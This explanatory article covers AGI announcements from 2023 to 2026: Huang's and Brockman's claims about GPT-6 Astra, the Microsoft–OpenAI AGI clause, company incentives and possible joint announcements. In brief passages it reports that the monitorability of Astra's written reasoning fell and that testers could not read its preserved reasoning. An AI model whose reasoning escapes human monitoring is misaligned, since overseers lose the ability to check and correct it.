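# Announcements of artificial general intelligence by AI companies and consortia, and how to verify them

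## What an AGI announcement is and who has made one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of mental work. An AGI announcement is a public statement by a company, its executives or a group of companies that such a system now exists. Several people in the industry made such statements between December 2025 and September 2026, but none supplied conclusive evidence. The companies that train the models hold most of the evidence that could settle the question.

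The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than today's AI companies. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says researchers adopted it in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they felt their field had become limited to single tasks such as chess and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Early ideas of such a machine included manual skill. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected one that could grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

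OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, contains the best-known company definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is based on work rather than thought, so a system meets it by doing most paid jobs better than people do, largely without supervision. Other definitions set different standards, so the same system can be AGI under one and not under another.

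OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Frontier developers support their claims of progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs one called ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions and counts the actions it takes to work out the rules and reach the goal. To play, a language model needs a harness, the software that gives it the tasks, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. The harness can change the score a great deal.

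### The announcements in order

*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) responds to two claims from autumn 2023 that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company had achieved AGI "internally", perhaps as a joke, and took it back within hours. A few weeks later, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, argued in earnest that AGI was already here. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, has also answered most of the later announcements.

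In December 2025 Integral AI, a company founded in 2021 by two former Google researchers, issued a press release from Tokyo announcing "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company had written its own test, which required the system to teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without existing datasets or human help, to do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and to use no more energy learning a skill than a human would. These criteria are more definite than most AGI definitions. Checking the energy criterion requires a figure for the machine and one for the person, and the release contains neither. The only evidence it offers is a statement that robots acquired new skills in real settings without supervision, and a mention of an interactive demonstration. It names no outside tester and gives no scores, so critics have little specific to dispute. Jad Tarifi, the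 chief executive, described the model as still in its infancy.

The next claim came in February 2026, in an invited *Nature* essay by four academics at UC San Diego: the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. The essay gives a detailed argument, which the companies' statements lack, but it is not an AGI announcement in the sense used here because the four were not speaking for a company. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, the essay first rejects requirements that no individual human meets, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every field. It then sorts the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. The four argued that current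 language models had already reached the expert tier, and that it would be odd to demand a revolutionary discovery of a machine, since few people ever make one.

Marcus and two colleagues, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replied in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus sets out the objection that the essay mistakes high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility, which is what the term was historically about. The two sides disagreed about which public facts count, and neither needed secret data to make its case.

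A month later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Headlines quoted that sentence without its context. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition he himself called ridiculous. Huang accepted it, but immediately noted that Fridman had not said the company must last. He suggested that an AI agent might make a small app that billions of people used briefly for 50 cents each, and that the business could then fold. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His only evidence was this thought experiment, since he had no example of such a company. In response to the headlines, Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*,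 pointed to recent research papers that reached the opposite conclusion and to the lack of a universally accepted definition.

The most senior claim yet from inside a frontier developer came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was more cautious in longer remarks quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected. The launch posts from OpenAI's official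 account went no further than benchmark results, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that they did not use the word "AGI".

The announcement came with a good deal of evidence, more than any earlier one. OpenAI published results on software engineering, mathematics, science and office tasks, and showed reporters a video of Astra operating a computer on spoken instructions. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 itself and confirmed a large advance, though Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. But it did not draw Brockman's conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone and adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not. Mike Knoop, a co-founder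 of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Two Australian researchers raised different kinds of objection in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if people did not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, questioned the concept of AGI, asking why economic value should mark the threshold of general intelligence. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. In her view, the public evidence cannot establish AGI, however high the scores, because there is no stable definition to measure against. Walsh's objection is easier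 to test, because anyone with access to Astra can look for the failures he expects.

Huang returned to the subject on 6 September, this time without qualifications. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. Huang wrote that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised another 400,000. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the post, since deleted, had put the number at 300,000. Huang did not define AGI in the post or mention the billion-dollar company from March. On the same day, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become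 common.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, and that the post felt to him like an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Business Today, which carried his reply, also reported that he credited Astra with only one or two items on his own ten-point list, though in a first reaction to Astra, quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten as far as he knew. The list comes from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year, and it includes writing a screenplay of Oscar quality and mastering a new video game within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than to measurement. But it faults Marcus for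 shifting his standard by arguing from the bet, where several items look more like superintelligence, after helping to write a definition of AGI. That criticism seems fair for the screenplay, since very few well-educated adults could write one, but it doesn't supply the definition missing from Huang's post.

Brockman reposted Huang's message and added that the world was moving into the AGI era, "whether you view it as this model, the last one ...". He also wrote that OpenAI could not have done it without close partners.

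Within four days, a frontier developer's president, its chip supplier and the builder of its data centre had all endorsed some version of the same claim. This is the nearest thing in the record to a collective announcement, but it falls well short of one because the three men issued no joint text and agreed on no definition. There appears to be no AGI announcement by an industry consortium, meaning several companies acting through one joint body or statement.

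### What the claimant keeps

A company that makes a claim like Brockman's holds most of the material an outsider would need to check it, and decides how much of that material to release.

The most basic item is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model under any conditions and repeat a test as often as needed. OpenAI's customers instead send questions to the company's servers and receive what its settings allow. On launch day, only a limited set of organisations had this access. The version OpenAI promised to its wider customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, so they cannot use it to repeat the cybersecurity tests in which the company reports top marks. ARC Prize had better access than most, but in the runs that produced 99.9%, the harness preserved Astra's reasoning from one step to the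 next in a form that the testers could not read.

A high test score may reflect memory rather than ability if the model trained on the questions or their answers. Only the developer can search the training data directly for this problem, called contamination. Outsiders can write new questions and keep them secret, but this helps more with testing the next model than with checking claims already made about the current one.

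Companies also report scores on their own tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed OpenAI revising published figures after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of its answers that contain made-up information, changed from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%. Both figures may have had an innocent explanation, such as a different setting or a corrected error, but because the test was internal, readers could not re-run it to find out which was right.

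Announcements about unreleased models are the hardest to verify, because nobody outside the company can use the model. Altman's withdrawn remark of 2023 concerned such a system. A company could plausibly announce AGI based on an internal model, since by the end of September 2026 OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release it had abandoned over safety concerns.

Government review does not necessarily let the public verify an AGI claim. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public. When reporters asked Brockman what the review involved, he declined to explain. The public learned that a review took place, but not what the reviewers examined or found.

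Outsiders can still test a product once it is on sale. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer support tasks and on reasoning across long documents. OpenAI's account of a generational leap does not include these results. But outsiders cannot choose which model the company releases or inspect what it keeps private.

### Sincerity, truth and proof

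People who dispute these announcements tend to conflate three questions that can easily have different answers: whether the speaker believes the statement, whether it is true under a given definition, and whether anyone outside the company can tell.

Huang's September post cannot be true or false until someone defines "AGI" as the post uses it. By the UC San Diego essay's standard, AGI existed before February 2026, so Astra may well be AGI but was not the first. By the standard in OpenAI's charter, Astra must be compared with human workers across most paid occupations, and no benchmark in the launch materials covers anything near that range. Some press reports also misstated the charter's definition. Forlini's article changes "most" economically valuable work to "all", and The Next Web attributes the phrase about systems smarter than humans to the charter, which defines AGI in terms of work.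 A reader who relied on either report would test Brockman's claim against the wrong definition.

Whether outsiders can verify an AGI claim depends on the definition as much as on access. Fridman's billion-dollar company is a crude test of intelligence, but people would notice a business of that size because it has customers and accounts. They would still need internal records to know how much humans had helped. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea remains hypothetical until somebody sees such a business. Integral AI's criteria are reasonably precise, but nobody can apply them without the company's logs and energy measurements. A claim can therefore be true even when nobody can confirm it, so a reviewer who reports "not verified" is not calling the claim false.

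Critics usually attack sincerity first, though it is the least informative of the three about the machine itself. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026. As The Next Web observed, that does not make the claim false. It does make Huang's word weaker evidence, which matters much more when there is no other evidence than when a body such as ARC Prize has run the test itself. Mixed messages from one company also don't prove that somebody is lying. Shortly before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said in the same conversation that it was "sort of" here. Both men may have meant what they said. Walsh agreed with Altman about the marketing but doubted that the term was so irrelevant to OpenAI, which he thinks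 needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has also at times tied commercial rights to AGI's arrival.

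## What a company gains and loses by announcing AGI

Under a contract that applied from July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In the later years, a share of OpenAI's revenue also depended on this. For the last six months of that period, the contract required outside experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The two companies had removed both the financial stakes and the verification requirement by the time OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026.

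### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power and did not want to earn it by building products. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence did not cover AGI itself. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license a given technology but did not have to.

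Brockman's post described AGI as a system that could master a field of study to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one human. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a different definition, which became public only in 2026, when the agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract repeats the work-based definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. OpenAI's board could declare that a system met this definition. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, reported that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

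Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that Microsoft probably found this an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, also expected most of the profit to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than from the investment. OpenAI got the cash and could regain control of its most valuable technology if AGI was declared. Until then, Microsoft's licence was safe. But OpenAI had reason to be cautious about a declaration, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and further investment. Microsoft could also block any change to OpenAI's structure, because it had put up 85% of the investors' money.

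By 2023 far more money was at stake. Microsoft invested another $10 billion that January. GeekWire reported from the trial that a memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. That year's agreement reportedly added a financial test for AGI. The companies did not publish it, but The Information described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the test as requiring a system to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. The original passage, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), requires only that the systems have "the ability to generate" those profits. Whether a system has that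 ability is a matter of opinion, whereas an auditor could confirm that a company had earned $100 billion.

Under either reading, the test protected Microsoft from losing its licence before OpenAI had systems that could repay its early investors in full. It also made OpenAI's exit much less valuable, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test makes sense as a way to protect an investor, but it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system that could do every job as well as a person might still fail it if competitors sold similar systems cheaply. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would do so prematurely.

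Microsoft had a chance to change this in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the conversion and could lose up to $10 billion if it missed a year-end deadline, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify it. The table shows what depended on the declaration.

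| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue, spread over a longer period than before | End once the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Continue through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Last until 2030 at the latest | End once the panel verifies AGI |
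| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Azure | No longer only through Azure |
| Microsoft's own attempts at AGI using OpenAI's technology | Subject to limits on computing power | Limits end once OpenAI declares AGI |

The largest regular sum at stake was OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, which Reuters put at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. In March 2026 OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI roughly $400 million a month that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost less than before, because it would keep access to the models through 2032. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered part of the loss as a shareholder, but it still had good reason to hope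 that the panel would reject a declaration.

Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start a review, not Microsoft or the panel. The panel could therefore have rejected a false declaration of AGI, but it could not have forced OpenAI to declare AGI if the company had achieved it and not announced it.

Almost nothing else about the panel became public. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed its members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would use. It added that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. The announcement also left out who would choose and pay the experts, what evidence they could demand from OpenAI, and whether they would publish their reasons. It set no standard of proof, so the same evidence could have led to opposite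 verdicts depending on whether the panel needed to be just over 50% sure or 95% sure.

When OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon, four months later, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). They confirmed that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence and its share of revenue, including revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. They also said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. This confirmed that a definition existed, but readers still could not tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the reported profit test or something newer. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft would still have gained from a refusal.

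The Amazon deal may have made a second payment depend on AGI, this time to OpenAI. While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion initially and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or went public. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In its final announcement, OpenAI mentioned only "certain conditions" for the $35 billion. GeekWire found that Amazon had blacked out the milestone in its own filing, though meeting it could require Amazon to pay on five business days' notice. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that stopped at AGI because he expected AGI soon. A deal that paid out at AGI would be consistent with that expectation.

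On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI out of their payment terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, which The Information put at $38 billion. Microsoft had by then collected about $9.5 billion through the relationship, according to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026). Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider.

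Each side gained some certainty, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's payments by declaring AGI and Microsoft no longer had a reason to dispute a declaration. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but Willison took the new wording to mean that the clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Brockman seemed to confirm this in September, when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (Axios, quoted in the newsletter Tech Trenches). There is no sign that anyone was appointed to the panel or that it ever reviewed a claim.

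Other industries have found better triggers for large payments. Reuters compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after a disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one such agreement covered, and issuers have since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often promise further payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. Drug approval is closer to the AGI panel's decision because it is also a judgement by experts. It works as a trigger because the agency applies known rules and has no stake in the sale. OpenAI and Microsoft could have published rules for their panel, but they removed the need for a panel.

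### What else a company can gain

Investors are the most obvious audience for an AGI announcement. OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion since 2015, is not close to making a profit, and will reportedly spend over $100 billion more than it earns by 2029. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its rival Anthropic had disclosed a similar filing a week earlier, ahead of its own listing in November. According to the Los Angeles Times, both listings are meant to pay for the attempt to build AGI. OpenAI's employees, who know its models best, also own shares whose price may depend on what the public believes about those models. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that the company planned to let them sell shares at its March valuation of $852 billion.

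It is less clear that the AGI label itself raises money. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value in May 2026, at $965 billion, without announcing AGI, and the Los Angeles Times credits the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, citing Bloomberg, reports that after Brockman's remarks OpenAI secured about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and might raise up to $20 billion in all. It had earlier hoped for at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. Too much else happened that autumn to isolate the effect of one briefing, but these figures don't prove that investors pay extra for the label.

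An announcement may even hurt a company that raises money on the promise of AGI. Once investors hear that the company has achieved it, they could reasonably ask where the profits are. Reuters noted that Altman has turned to talking about superintelligence, meaning AI that does things humans cannot, and this gives investors something else to wait for.

OpenAI's suppliers have a more direct interest, because several of them are also its investors. Nvidia invested $30 billion in a $110 billion funding round. Amazon joined the same round, and Tom's Hardware reports that the deal added $100 billion over eight years to OpenAI's existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had $625 billion of cloud orders on its books, and Foley reports that 45% of them, or about $280 billion, came from OpenAI. Some market watchers doubted that OpenAI would earn enough to pay. Those orders look safer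 if people believe that OpenAI has AGI, so a supplier that endorses the claim also makes its own future sales look more secure.

Business customers probably care less about the label, since they can try the product. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, sees companies moving towards using several AI vendors at once, and thinks that OpenAI now has to be the best to attract cloud providers. That gives it a reason to be *seen* as the best, and "AGI" is the most impressive thing a developer can call a model. But the effect may not last beyond the first trial. The author of Tech Trenches, who uses these models on software projects, wrote that the label would not decide whether he used Astra, and that he still has to check its work. (He is one customer, and an annoyed one.)

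Announcing AGI could plausibly help a company recruit, but this is mostly guesswork. Leading researchers can get offers worth millions of dollars, and people who have spent their careers trying to build AGI may accept less to work where they think it exists. But they may instead prefer a company that is still trying to build it.

An announcement could bring political influence too. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says he suspects that companies present their technology as so dangerous that only they can be trusted to run it, so that everyone else comes to depend on them. A government that believes a company has AGI has strong reasons to consult it, protect it or buy part of it. Mint reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was discussing a government stake with the Trump administration. Those talks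 began months before Brockman's remarks, so OpenAI did not need an AGI announcement to start them.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Musk has accused OpenAI of understating its progress. In a complaint reproduced by HackerNoon, he alleged that OpenAI had already reached the threshold of AGI and, despite promising to develop AGI for humanity rather than for profit, locked the technology away to make money. If that were true, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to deny that it had AGI, because it could license a "pre-AGI" system to Microsoft.

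The main example in Musk's complaint is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The complaint relies on a statement by Microsoft scientists that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early version of AGI. But they also called that version "still incomplete", which does not help Musk's case. The courts did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI. At the 2026 trial, the judge treated the dispute as a case about broken promises and barred detailed argument about the risks of AGI, The Information reported. The jury rejected the suit on 18 May because Musk had brought it too late.

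Another reason for a company to stay silent is that rivals respond when they think they are behind. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI is an example. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. In December 2025, OpenAI reportedly declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 beat it on benchmarks. If benchmark results can provoke that reaction, a credible claim to AGI could lead competitors to spend more and copy faster. A company that was really ahead might therefore prefer to use its system privately for as long as it could.

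A company that announces AGI also takes a security risk, because it tells criminals and foreign intelligence services that its model's weights are worth stealing. An announcement without details would give thieves little technical help, but it could attract more capable ones.

Regulators and people who want AI development to slow down would also take notice. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes a substantial fall in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning, although monitoring of its actions improved. Few people outside the field would care about this in a report on an ordinary product, but if the company also says the product is AGI, the finding becomes an argument for government control. OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution in the same week that Brockman spoke, and a company that claims AGI while issuing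 such warnings will have to explain why it does not stop. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public before 2027 because it wanted to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Once a company sells shares, false statements to investors can bring legal liability, which is another reason for careful wording.

These costs fall mainly on a company that issues a formal statement with a definition and evidence. An executive who gives a personal opinion and lets users decide avoids most of them and still gets press coverage. Companies therefore have reason to speak vaguely whether or not they have AGI, so the vagueness of the claims made so far doesn't tell us much about whether they have it.

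A company would find it difficult to keep AGI completely secret, at least from a close partner. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research covered models built only for internal use, the kind OpenAI might have wanted to hide. The published terms do not specify how Microsoft would have learned that such a model existed. The April announcement does not mention whether those research rights survived.

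### Are AGI claims just marketing?

Kersting argues that companies talk up AGI because they have made huge investments that "have to pay off". Many academics shared his doubts when he spoke in March 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents were predicting what those methods could achieve, well before Astra existed, so the survey cannot settle whether a later claim is true. It is also not evidence of whether the people making the claim believe it.

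Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, offered a less cynical explanation in the same article. People who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, many AGI claims are sincere, and staff would tend to make them even without a financial motive. But sincerity hardly makes the claims more reliable, because employees of a company that mainly attracts optimists may agree with one another and still be wrong.

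The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft offers a rough test of the marketing view. For a while, OpenAI could have gained a great deal by formally declaring AGI and convincing an expert panel, because this would have ended its payments to Microsoft. If AGI claims were mainly marketing, executives should have made them where nobody would check them and avoided the panel. Their public statements fit this fairly well. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder pointed out, while the contract still depended on it. Reuters reports that late that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. There is no public record of OpenAI asking the panel to verify this claim.

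OpenAI may have had other reasons to hold back. Altman may have been using the term loosely, or OpenAI may have thought that its models met his idea of AGI but not the definition in the contract. It may also have valued Microsoft's goodwill more than the money, or the panel may not yet have existed. None of these explanations requires anyone to have lied, but they all suggest that what an executive meant by "AGI" on a podcast differed from what OpenAI was prepared to prove.

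Brockman's briefing on 3 September 2026 came 129 days after the amendment. By then OpenAI owed Microsoft the same percentage whether or not it had AGI, so he did not make the claim to escape those payments. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A financial motive may remain because Amazon's milestone is still secret, but Brockman said that no contract trigger was left, which suggests that the milestone does not involve AGI.

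The amendment removed a check on declaring AGI along with the motive for doing so. In March 2026, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft, with about $400 million a month at stake, would have had a reason to look for flaws in it. By September, Brockman could say, without having to convince anyone, that AGI had arrived. A panel applying the 2019 definition would probably have asked how Astra performed on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI had left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the safety report. As the newsletter concedes, the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. Even a high score would not have proved AGI, because the test uses single tasks rather than whole jobs.

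A motive to exaggerate makes Brockman's and Huang's claims weaker evidence, but it doesn't make them false. Suppose that before any announcement, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has AGI under some agreed definition, and that the company would announce it 90% of the time if it did. If the company had little to gain and would announce AGI only 10% of the time if it didn't have it, the announcement would be nine times as likely if true as if false. This likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 69%. If the company had a strong motive to exaggerate and would announce AGI 60% of the time even if it didn't have it, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the estimate would rise only to about 27%.

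The percentages are invented, but the estimate goes up in both cases. An announcement would count against the claim only if companies with AGI were less likely to announce it than companies without it, which could happen if the reasons for silence were strong enough. Otherwise, a reader who discovers the motive should lower their estimate towards 20%, but not below it.

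## Why companies would announce together, and what their joint word is worth

No consortium appears to have announced AGI, but frontier developers already sign joint statements on safety and share some confidential information. If several of them announced AGI together, many people would find it more convincing than one company's claim, because rivals rarely help promote each other's products. The announcement would be much stronger evidence if each company had tested the system separately before signing. But companies could have many reasons to sign other than believing the claim.

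### Routes to a joint announcement

The simplest reason for companies to announce a model together is that they built it together, perhaps by pooling their chips to train one that none of them could afford alone. One company might also let others use a model that it does not sell to the public. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes a similar arrangement called Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of organisations exclusive access to its model Mythos Preview so that they could look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Such a group could vouch only for what Anthropic's terms of access allowed it to find out about the model.

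In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that kept this promise would be a natural co-signer of the project's announcement. But because it had stopped competing, it might have no comparable model of its own to test the new one against.

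OpenAI would apparently decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and had the right values, so it could avoid the obligation by making a pessimistic forecast. The promise may also have lapsed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) mentions only that OpenAI may at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after his post.

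Companies might also announce AGI together because they had agreed on what it means. If they published their definition, outsiders could apply it to each company's system and compare the results. But the companies would know their own test scores when they chose the definition, and could set the standard just below what their best models can do.

Another motive is to avoid a dispute over credit. If two developers get similar results within weeks of each other, attacking each other's claim to have been first would damage both. They could instead announce together and share the credit.

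A joint statement spreads the blame if the claim turns out to be false, so no company has to face investors and regulators alone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to agreements to slow AI development, lists legal risks that include private lawsuits, directors' duties to shareholders and disputes over liability. Companies would have to settle similar questions before signing a joint AGI claim. This could make the claim more reliable, because a company that might have to pay if a partner's evidence is false has good reason to ask to see that evidence.

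Finally, developers may want to present a shared position to governments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set safety standards and meet regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In November, ten AI companies and six national governments backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere among the companies, and notes that Google and Meta had not signed. Neither document is an AGI announcement, despite the accord's title, but a joint AGI claim could take the same form, perhaps alongside a request for public money or for rules that would also bind competitors.

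### The Frontier Model Forum and the MAGIC proposal

The closest thing to a permanent consortium of frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances", according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* limits these advances to abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously. The agreement would not cover the news that a member's model had become as good as an accountant.

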